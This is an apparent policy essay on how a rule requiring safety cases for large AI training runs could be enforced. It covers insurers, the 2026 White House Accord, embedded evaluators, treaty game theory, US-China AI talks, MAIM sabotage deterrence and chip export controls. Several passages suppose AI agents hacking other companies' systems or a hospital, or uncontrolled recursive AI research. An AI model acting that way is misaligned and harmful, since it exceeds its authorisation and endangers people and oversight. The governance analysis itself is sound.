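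Insurers would be more useful against smaller and more frequent harms. If a developer had to pay whenever its agents broke into another company's systems, an insurer would soon have claims data and could charge careless developers more. The insurer might also require better security for model weights. A government could ban uninsured frontier training runs, but a developer would then need only one insurer willing to take the risk.

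### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they hack into systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each check that this monitoring works. An independent board committee should oversee the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

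These are sensible precautions, but the accord does not create a penalty or put a federal agency in charge of compliance. It also does not name the auditors or specify what they must test. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they will help decide how they are audited.

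A former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States makes a sharper criticism in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The committee can impose conditions on foreign deals to protect national security, and by law its agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the signatories say only that they "believe each company should" adopt the four layers. The negotiator argues that a government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. The accord uses "will" only for the regular meetings, and it leaves the companies with the same commercial reasons to push ahead.

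The wording of a company's commitment matters even under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might be able to act against a firm that promised an annual audit and never held one. If the firm had said only that it believed it should hold an annual audit, the commission would have to show that the firm never believed this, which would be much harder to prove.

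Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord's provision for outside assessment and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements, but Gujarat's experience supports her concern. The accord lets each developer find its own auditor, the arrangement that produced the false pollution reports there.

Little of what followed has strengthened the accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports two executive orders from the same day. One requires federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the other revises a government website. The president's Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by about the start of February 2027, and it could recommend binding audits.

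### Evaluators inside the companies

Two of the signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised something more demanding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies. He committed Anthropic to admitting them whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The accord both companies signed 17 days later asks for an outside auditor or evaluator but does not require anyone to work inside the company.

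An embedded evaluator could see far more than an annual auditor. Under the example rule, it might learn on the first day that a run had started without an accepted safety case, which would leave the authority nearly the full three months to act. It could also question engineers and watch a model's behaviour change during training. For a rule that must be enforced quickly, this access is probably the most useful thing any private body could offer.

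An evaluator invited by a company cannot block the company's decisions. It can warn the managers and, if its contract allows, the public. The company could respond by ending the contract, which would mainly damage its own reputation. Fear of that damage may restrain a company that wants customers and regulators to trust it, but it is much less likely to do so when a rival is about to overtake the company.

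In other industries, the powers of on-site inspectors vary widely. An American slaughterhouse generally cannot operate unless a federal inspector is present, and the inspector can stop the line. The Federal Aviation Administration, by contrast, let some of Boeing's own employees carry out certification work on its behalf. A congressional inquiry into the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people, cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents reported potential undue pressure. In 2019 the agency took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft.

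Embedded AI evaluators would not be the developer's employees, but without a law behind them they would have none of the meat inspector's power. A government could change this fairly cheaply by requiring developers to admit evaluators, paying the evaluators from a levy on the industry, and moving them between companies every year or two. It could also require evaluators to report an unapproved run within 24 hours and forbid the developer to dismiss them for doing so. Rotation would make evaluators less likely to side with their hosts, but companies would certainly object because each evaluator would take one developer's secrets to the next.

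### What needs public power

Private bodies can supply most of the information an enforcer needs and some of the expert judgement. But their decisions are binding on a developer only if a government makes them so.

| Function | What private bodies can do | What needs public power |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | Develop tests and detailed methods | Deciding the threshold and how much risk is acceptable |
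| Monitoring | Audit records, inspect security and watch training from inside | Guaranteeing access and protecting people who report a breach |
| Finding a breach | Gather evidence and give an expert opinion | Making a finding with legal effect |
| Punishing | Withdraw a certificate or insurance cover, or impose fines under a licence | Making the certificate or cover compulsory, and collecting fines from a company that refuses to pay |
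| Physically stopping | Cut the power or withdraw computing services, if they run the data centre | Ordering the shutdown and enforcing it against an unwilling operator |
| Hearing appeals | Arbitrate disputes over test results | Giving a final ruling through an independent court |

A public agency could accept or reject safety cases, and so could a licensed private regulator if the government assigned the cases, tested the regulator with planted flaws and could reverse its decisions. A private regulator might be the best option for a country with few experts of its own. It would be a poor option if the government's own military was training the model, because the government could replace a regulator that rejected the safety case.

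Using private bodies would also spread authority less than it seems if only a few were good enough. In financial auditing, for example, four firms were left to audit nearly all of the largest American companies after Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. When one of them, KPMG, admitted in 2005 to helping clients evade tax, prosecutors let it pay $456 million and avoid a trial, reportedly in part because they feared losing another big firm. Similarly, all three of the largest rating agencies kept their licences after the 2008 financial crisis, although American regulators barred Standard & Poor's from rating one type of mortgage security for a year in 2015.

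A market for reviewing frontier AI could become even more concentrated, since it would have a handful of customers and few people able to do the work. *Both eyes open* raises the possibility that existing institutions would mainly divide the market between them. If two firms reviewed every large training run in the world, each would know the secrets of several rival developers, and a flaw in a test they both used could let a dangerous model through everywhere. Governments could not easily withdraw either firm's licence, because the other might be unable to take over its work. They could limit each firm's share of the reviews to make room for a third and a fourth, but there might be too few frontier runs for any of the four to earn enough to keep its experts.

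## How far can an agreement go with almost no enforcement?

Private regulators need a government to back them, but no higher authority exists to enforce agreements between governments. Under a minimal-enforcement agreement, governments don't create a body to punish one that violates the agreement. The agreement can still hold if each government has its own reasons to comply, and economists have studied when that is likely.

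### Why large coalitions tend to achieve little

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked which treaties could survive without an outside enforcer. He counted a treaty as self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

A simplified version of his model has 20 identical countries. When one country restrains itself, every country gains 1 point, but the restrained country also loses 2.5 points. No country would do this alone. If all 20 did it, each would end up with 20 − 2.5 = 17.5 points.

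Suppose three countries sign a treaty. Each member gains 3 points and loses 2.5, for a net gain of 0.5, while each outsider gains 3 and loses nothing. If one member left, the other two would each lose 2.5 points to gain 2, so they would quit too and the first would end up with nothing. Each member therefore stays. An outsider that joined would go from 3 points to 1.5, so outsiders stay out and the treaty holds with three members.

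With ten members, each gets 7.5 points. If one leaves, it gets 9 points and the other nine still get 6.5 each, so they keep the treaty going. Members could threaten to abandon the treaty if anyone left, but nobody would believe them because they would each lose 6.5 points by doing so. Countries would keep leaving until only three remained.

If restraint costs more, the threat becomes believable in a larger group, because the members have less to lose by giving up.

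| Cost of restraint to each country | Members in a stable treaty | Total gain from that treaty | Total gain if all 20 took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 3 | 52.5 | 350 |
| 10.5 points | 11 | 104.5 | 190 |
| 17.5 points | 18 | 45 | 50 |

Barrett's main result is that a treaty with almost no enforcement comes close to full cooperation only when full cooperation would bring little benefit. A long list of signatures may therefore be a poor sign that a treaty has changed anything.

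The result depends on the assumptions that countries are identical, that they can see what the others do, and that outsiders benefit fully from the members' restraint. It also depends on members being able neither to pay outsiders to join nor to refuse to trade with them, so they can respond to a departure only by relaxing their own restraint. The Montreal Protocol used both payments and trade restrictions, and every country joined.

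The example rule also differs from the model in that very few countries could carry out a training run of 10^26 operations. Suppose there were only two, and each gave up 1.5 points a month by showing restraint. Each would still gain 0.5 points a month overall if both complied, and either would stop complying if the other stopped. A treaty between them could therefore include every country capable of such a run and still be self-enforcing.

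But this works only if each side notices when the other cheats. A side that cheated secretly would get 1 point a month instead of 0.5, until its rival found out and the treaty collapsed. Over two years, it would score more by cheating than by complying if it stayed undetected for more than twelve months. It would be much more tempted to cheat if it could use those months to build an AI system that gave it a lasting advantage.

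### When countries mainly need reassurance

The countries in Barrett's model are tempted to leave because the others will go on protecting them. But under a weakest-link rule, a country that breaks the rule also loses the protection. Suppose each of the 20 countries gets 20 points if all of them comply and nothing if even one does not, and each still loses 2.5 points by complying. A member that left would get nothing instead of 17.5 points, so a treaty with all 20 countries is stable.

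A world in which nobody complies is also stable, because no government would give up 2.5 points if it expected another to break the rule. The problem is now trust, as in the stag hunt between two racing governments.

In this example, a government should comply if it sees at least a 12.5 percent chance that all 19 others will. If the others decide independently, it must be about 90 percent sure of each one. If only one other country had enough chips to matter, being 12.5 percent sure of that country would be enough. Reassuring governments is therefore much easier when few states can break the rule.

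The campaign against smallpox succeeded even though the World Health Organization could not punish governments that neglected vaccination. Nearly every government wanted the disease gone, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for vaccines. The last natural case occurred in 1977. A rule on AI training would be harder to maintain without enforcement, because some governments doubt the danger and any government might gain an advantage by breaking the rule.

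Even with smallpox, one government faced such a temptation. The Soviet Union donated a large share of the vaccine, but according to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its secret biological weapons programme, it also produced the virus as a weapon.

### A ban without inspectors

That programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. Nearly 190 states have joined. The Convention has no inspectors, only a small support office in Geneva. A government that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

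The United States had little to lose by joining. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because they added little to a nuclear arsenal and poorer countries might copy them. As Barrett's model would predict, the ban attracted many members when it required some of the most important ones to give up only something they no longer wanted.

The Soviet government wanted biological weapons, and it greatly expanded its programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It ran part of the programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme at its height. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Convention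 gave them no right to visit the plant.

Other governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the anthrax outbreak. By then, the programme had run for most of two decades despite a treaty that banned it. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for keeping the treaty's official documents.

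Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If Soviet leaders believed this, inspections in both countries might have removed one of their reasons for continuing. But this is one insider's recollection, and the Soviet military might have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans were doing.

Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose secrets without catching cheats. In 2022 Russia became the first country to make a formal complaint to the Security Council under the Convention, accusing the United States of military biological work in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

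The Convention has probably helped make biological weapons disreputable, since no government now claims a right to have them. But the Soviet case is strong evidence that a norm alone will not stop a great power that sees a military advantage in cheating. An unapproved training run would also be easier to hide than a biological weapons program in one respect, because the secret would have to last only about three months.

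### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have begun with talks and warnings rather than a ban. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that they held their first AI dialogue shortly before the two presidents met in Washington in late September. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), says the dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and that the two countries agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *Always under human control*, reports that in China's account of the talks, President Xi told President Trump that they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. CBS News reports that both governments announced the incident channel, along with faster work on military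 crisis communications.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (WGCU, 2026) calls this a new move for him, but found no details about what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would begin. China's summary promises greater cooperation on AI, according to *Xi embraces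 Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times).

The claim about military decisions comes from Bessent, who says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the presidents agreed humans should always take part in such decisions and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The two accounts are compatible, but Xi's words are much broader.

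In November 2024, the White House published a narrower understanding between President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers much more but is much less definite. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide what counts as a major military action and how much human participation is enough. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

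| Arrangement | American account | Chinese account | Is it working? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits, and share testing practices | Continue talking and jointly prevent misuse | Yes, at least one round by 24 September |
| Incident channel | A direct way to alert each other to serious incidents | Beijing also announced it | Not as of mid-November |
| Guardrails | Trump says the two presidents will create some together | Greater cooperation on AI | No published text |
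| Military decisions | Humans always take part, and AI does not act alone in major actions | AI should remain under human control | No published definitions or monitoring |

Presidents Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and Trump says Xi will attend, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Tariffs may take up some of the time they could spend on AI, because the US-China trade truce expires on 10 January.

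### What the talks could do for the example rule

The incident channel could not yet carry much useful information. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other.

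The United States has no federal law that does this, and reports under California's law go to a state office with no role in the talks with China. An American company could therefore obey the law while federal officials learned about an incident from Beijing.

The experts VOA interviewed suggest several events that might require a warning. Triolo mentions an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says both leaders should quickly hear about an incident that affected the systems controlling nuclear weapons.

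Warnings like these could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's AI agent hacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing might think the US government had ordered an attack. Both governments would want to correct that misunderstanding, so getting them to use the channel would take little enforcement. In a similar 1972 agreement, the American and Soviet navies adopted rules to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. The agreement had no penalties, but officers met every year to discuss complaints, and most accounts credit it with making such encounters less frequent.

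But a channel is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks that an AI channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how the governments protected sensitive information.

None of the suggested warnings would cover a breach of the example rule, because a company that starts a run without an accepted safety case has not yet had an accident or damaged a foreign computer. The governments could close this gap by notifying each other before every run above 10^26 operations, stating where it would take place, when it would start and which regulator had accepted the safety case. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1988, promising each other at least 24 hours' notice before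 launching long-range ballistic missiles.

Notification would not show that the safety case was any good, and a government could leave a secret run off the list. Such a run would be harder to detect than a missile launch, which is easy to see from space, because a large data centre looks much the same whether it is training a new model or serving customers. But each government could compare the notices with its own intelligence. If it found an unannounced run, it could demand an explanation and stop restraining its own developers until it got one. This is the reciprocal threat in the two-country version of Barrett's model, and it would be more useful than a promise with no way of noticing a breach.

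Even this might be too ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the limit of what the US-China relationship allows. He says cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects is more likely, and could help the two countries' regulators ask for similar evidence in a safety case, but it would not oblige either of them to reject a bad one.

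### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Governments could also restrain one another through fear. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrence system called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain overwhelming power through AI would have to expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded.

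Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that rivals would make this threat anyway. If one state alone had superintelligence, it might develop new weapons so quickly that even a nuclear arsenal could not protect its rivals. Those rivals could not rely on its promise to use the technology peacefully, so they would have a strong reason to intervene early. They would also have the means, because frontier projects depend on large, hot data centres that are hard to hide, on supplies of specialised chips, and on companies whose security is often poor.

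They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. They think this could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, or produce a system that nobody controls.

Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project before it is finished. The state making the threat therefore does not need to survive a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat can work even if the victim cannot tell who sabotaged its project.

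The proposal includes several measures to keep attacks rare and limited. States would tell one another which activities they considered intolerable, and try mild interference before anything more destructive. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a physical attack would endanger fewer people. They could also add inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states had agreed on something easier to verify.

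MAIM could begin without a treaty or an agency because no state would need anyone's permission to act. But it concentrates power heavily if we measure concentration by the smallest group that can act, since a single government could order an attack and no other party could veto it. A worker on a Toyota production line can similarly stop the line by pulling a cord, but a mistaken stop wastes a few minutes of work, whereas a mistaken attack on a data centre could start a war.

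### Would the threat deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, doubt that the threat of sabotage would make a state halt its AI project. As Hendrycks and Khoja describe their argument, the state loses the project whether it halts or is sabotaged, so it may have little reason to halt.

Invented numbers can illustrate the objection. Suppose a successful project would be worth 100 points to a government and has a 20 percent chance of surviving attempts at sabotage. If sabotage only ended the project, continuing would be worth 20 points on average and stopping would be worth nothing. To deter the government, sabotage would have to do at least 25 points of further damage, since an 80 percent chance of losing 25 points cancels the average gain of 20. Wasted data centres would be expensive, but a government that expected success to let it dominate the world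 might think the gamble worthwhile.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if it does not make a rival stop. The rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres, leaving less for research. It might also choose safer methods if the threats focused on the most dangerous ones. If it hid its work and refused to negotiate, other states would have better evidence of its intentions. These are reasons to expect a slower race, which is a weaker result than deterrence.

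Peter Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is sceptical of the whole scheme. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one state could get far enough ahead to dominate, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research might widen such a gap very quickly. Much therefore depends on the speed of automated research, which nobody has yet observed from start to finish.

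### Would a rival notice in time?

Even a government willing to act has to know when a project becomes dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* presents the difficulty of knowing this as the main objection to MAIM. A state that saw too little might miss a breakthrough or attack a project that was no threat.

David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, argues that recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months or years. They think that if it proved very fast, states could use better monitoring to enforce an earlier limit.

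They also reject the complaint that MAIM lacks clear limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. This is a fair argument that deterrence can work even when its limits are somewhat vague. But everybody would notice a national blackout, while a company could switch from human researchers to AI systems without looking any different from outside. Power and heat measurements can show that chips are busy, but not whether people or AI systems are directing the research.

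*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) names three conditions for stability. States must be able to see one another's progress and to sabotage one another, and a dangerous project must take long enough for others to respond. These conditions can conflict with ordinary security. Security strong enough to keep thieves from stealing a model would also keep rival governments from watching the project and reassuring themselves.

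### Would an attack stay limited?

Rehman and colleagues also warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but say it comes from the race for superintelligence, not from MAIM. They argue that governments will spy on rival projects and prepare to disrupt them anyway, so it would be safer to agree in advance on limited responses.

That is only partly convincing. Clear communication should reduce misunderstandings, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want international opinion to become more accepting of sabotage in self-defence. Greater acceptance would make it easier for a government to justify an attack based on a mistake. The risk would also grow with the number of governments able to act. If each of five states had a 2 percent chance of launching a mistaken attack each year, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10 percent a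 year and about 40 percent over five years.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disable Iran's nuclear programme. But inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the attacks of 2025, and an attack on an AI project could have the same effect. The victim might rebuild in a hidden or better protected place, and its rivals would then know less than before.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing, especially if states cannot credibly promise not to use AI to dominate one another. They still think cooperation and carefully designed deterrence might both be part of an alternative to racing. This seems reasonable if the threat supports an agreement that both sides can check. Without such an agreement, each government would have to guess whether its rival was about to win.

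MAIM would be a poor way to enforce the example rule. Few governments would risk war because a company had started training with an incomplete safety case, so rivals would not take the threat seriously. The threat is more believable against an open attempt to automate AI research on a huge scale, which might come long after a developer first broke the rule. To use the threat earlier, states would need a reliable way to detect a training run and agreement on how dangerous it was. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement, so MAIM would work best with some of the institutions it was supposed to make unnecessary.

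## Can control of AI chips replace a central authority?

Governments could withhold the chips a rival's data centre needs instead of threatening to sabotage the data centre. A few states and companies supply the machines, factories and designs needed to make every advanced AI chip, so they can already cut others off. They could help enforce the example rule without founding an agency, but the power to enforce it would stay with those few states and companies.

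### From the lithography machine to the cloud

Companies that design advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia, usually own no factories, so they send their designs to a contract manufacturer. The manufacturer uses lithography machines to print the pattern for each chip's tens of billions of transistors onto silicon, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light. Another plant joins the chip to very fast memory. Companies such as Dell and Super Micro then build the chips into servers, which reach data centres directly or through distributors and resellers. Cloud companies rent computing time on them to remote customers.

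The shares below are rounded industry estimates for 2025.

| Stage | Leading companies | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC (Taiwan) | 70 percent of revenue, and about 90 percent of the most advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly all |
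| AI chip design | Nvidia (United States) | 80 percent or more of sales |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (United States) | A little over 60 percent of spending |

Newcomers struggle to enter advanced chipmaking because a leading factory costs tens of billions of dollars and ASML's lithography machines took decades to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that fewer than two dozen plants could make reasonably advanced chips in 2023, and that only TSMC, Samsung and Intel worked at the leading edge. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) points out that no state has the whole supply chain for frontier chips within its borders.

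The supply chain involves many more companies between the factory and the data centre. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a few major distributors that sell to many small resellers around the world. A government can track ASML's customers far more easily than these sellers' customers.

### Power that is already concentrated

Making a new chip requires every stage of the supply chain, so a single government that controls one essential stage can stop the supply on its own. The United States has the most leverage because it is home to Nvidia and the largest cloud companies, and it also claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology. ASML's machines contain American parts, which helped the United States persuade the Dutch government to keep the most advanced machines out of China.

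A chokepoint removes the need for a new enforcer only because someone already has the power to enforce. Countries that depend on American chips have no vote on how the United States uses that power, and the US may use it for purposes other than safety. In December 2025, for example, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. If an enforcer could sell exemptions from a safety rule, the rule would provide little protection.

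Withholding chips also works slowly. A developer that already has thirty thousand chips needs no more for the example run, and those chips can keep working for years. To stop a run within weeks, an enforcer has to control chips that their owners have already installed.

### American export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies responded partly by renting chips in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

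The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete the example run.

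The rule also covers chips already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the owner of a foreign data centre needs permission if it later starts using its chips to serve these customers above the limit. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. This gives Washington some control over how a data centre owner in Malaysia uses its chips, although no international body granted it that authority.

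American law may not grant it either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. BIS now says the restriction has applied since 2023. If a court disagreed, the United States could lose much of its control over foreign data centres until Congress acted.

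### Partners who are also under control

Four days before the rule took effect, the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, the supply-chain agreement with nine partners described earlier. All ten countries belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group founded in December 2025 to reduce dependence on suppliers that might use their position to apply pressure. The declaration covers sensitive technology and the ports, energy systems and networks that the supply chain relies on. VOA's list of signatories does not include the Netherlands, home of ASML, or Taiwan, home of TSMC.

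Partner countries cooperate with the United States but do not share control of its licences, and they are still subject to American controls. Singapore signed the declaration, but the November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going there, as well as to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. Chips for companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates, another signatory, also need a licence unless they involve only approved companies. Chip designers based in Israel, a third signatory, face new obstacles to having their chips made.

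China objects to both measures. Besides its complaint about exclusive groupings, its foreign ministry responded to the declaration by saying that AI should benefit all humanity. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports that the foreign and commerce ministries also opposed the November rule. China may well want to cooperate with the United States on AI safety, but it has little reason to see export controls as part of that cooperation.

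### Smuggling and Chinese substitutes

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate would be enough for four clusters the size of the one in the example run. Belfield had judged in 2024 that diversion was relatively small. They could both be right, because 140,000 chips were a small share of world production but far too many for a weakest-link rule to work.

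Inspections do not always catch smugglers. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that the men allegedly deceived inspectors about equipment that had already left. BIS has also struggled with a small budget and old technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think it would still be short of resources.

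China can also make its own chips. Ansari cites conflicting assessments of their quality. One describes Chinese manufacturing as generations behind in areas such as lithography, while another finds some Chinese chips approaching recent Western designs. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even at half the speed of the chips in the example, that many could carry out three such runs at once.

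Export controls therefore seem able to limit how many large models China trains, but they probably can't prevent a single training run of 10^26 operations. They may also become less effective over time. In Ansari's mathematical model, very strict controls speed up a rival's own chip development, while lenient ones let the rival keep evading them. The more successfully China replaces foreign suppliers, the less the United States and its partners can demand in return for chips.

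### Denying chips is different from enforcing a safety rule

An export control depends mainly on who the customer is and where it is based, while the example rule depends on whether an independent body has accepted a safety case. Under the November rule, a Chinese company with an excellent safety case could have trouble renting a thousand advanced chips in Singapore, while an American company with no safety case could buy a hundred thousand in Texas.

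The United States could change this by forbidding Nvidia and the cloud companies to supply any developer, American or foreign, that started a run without approval. This would enforce the safety rule through the same chokepoints, but only for as long as the American government wanted it enforced. If the United States exempted its own developers, the Netherlands could threaten to stop selling and servicing ASML's machines, and Taiwan could threaten to withhold chips. But American developers could keep using the chips they had, and both governments would find it hard to carry out such a threat because they rely on the United States for their security.

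Chips would be more useful as a reward. If China could buy them freely once it accepted the rule and let inspectors verify its compliance, it would have a reason to join, much as the Montreal Protocol offered its members trade and money. A country that is denied chips whatever it does has no such reason. But selling China the chips would reduce the United States' lead, which the export controls are partly meant to preserve, so Washington would have to decide whether keeping that lead mattered more than getting China to join.

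### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

A cloud company can act much faster than a chip supplier because it can suspend a customer's account during a training run. It already records how many chips each customer uses, for how long and how they are connected. The example run would take about 69 million chip-hours. The company could ask for proof of an accepted safety case once a customer had used, say, a quarter of that on one job, and stop the job if no proof arrived.

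The November rule already pushes data centres towards this role. Suppliers must record how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers, and a refusal to provide this information counts as a warning sign. A safety rule would also require checks on what the customer is doing. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, without reading the customer's data. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to hide their training, and splitting a job among several providers makes detection harder.

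Barnett suggests that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to use cloud services instead. This would keep the chips in a few large data centres that an authority could monitor, while still giving small companies access to them. It would also give the cloud companies more power. Google trains frontier models itself, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in developers, so each might have to cut off a business partner or would benefit from cutting off a competitor. A regulator would need to check that they were neither too lenient with partners nor too harsh with competitors. Developers that own their chips would remain outside the system.

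### Building part of the rule into the chip

Devices inside the chips could also cover those owners. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine such devices with a chip registry and limits on the production and sale of chips. They argue that a pause would need all of these, but admit that some of the hardware is not ready.

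The simplest device is a meter that counts operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for measuring performance, but Nvidia did not design them to resist tampering. In one proposed design, thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip would each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's transistors. A meter on one chip would count only that chip's share of a training run, which in the example is about 3 × 10^21 operations for each of the thirty thousand chips. The chips would therefore also have to record which others they were working with.

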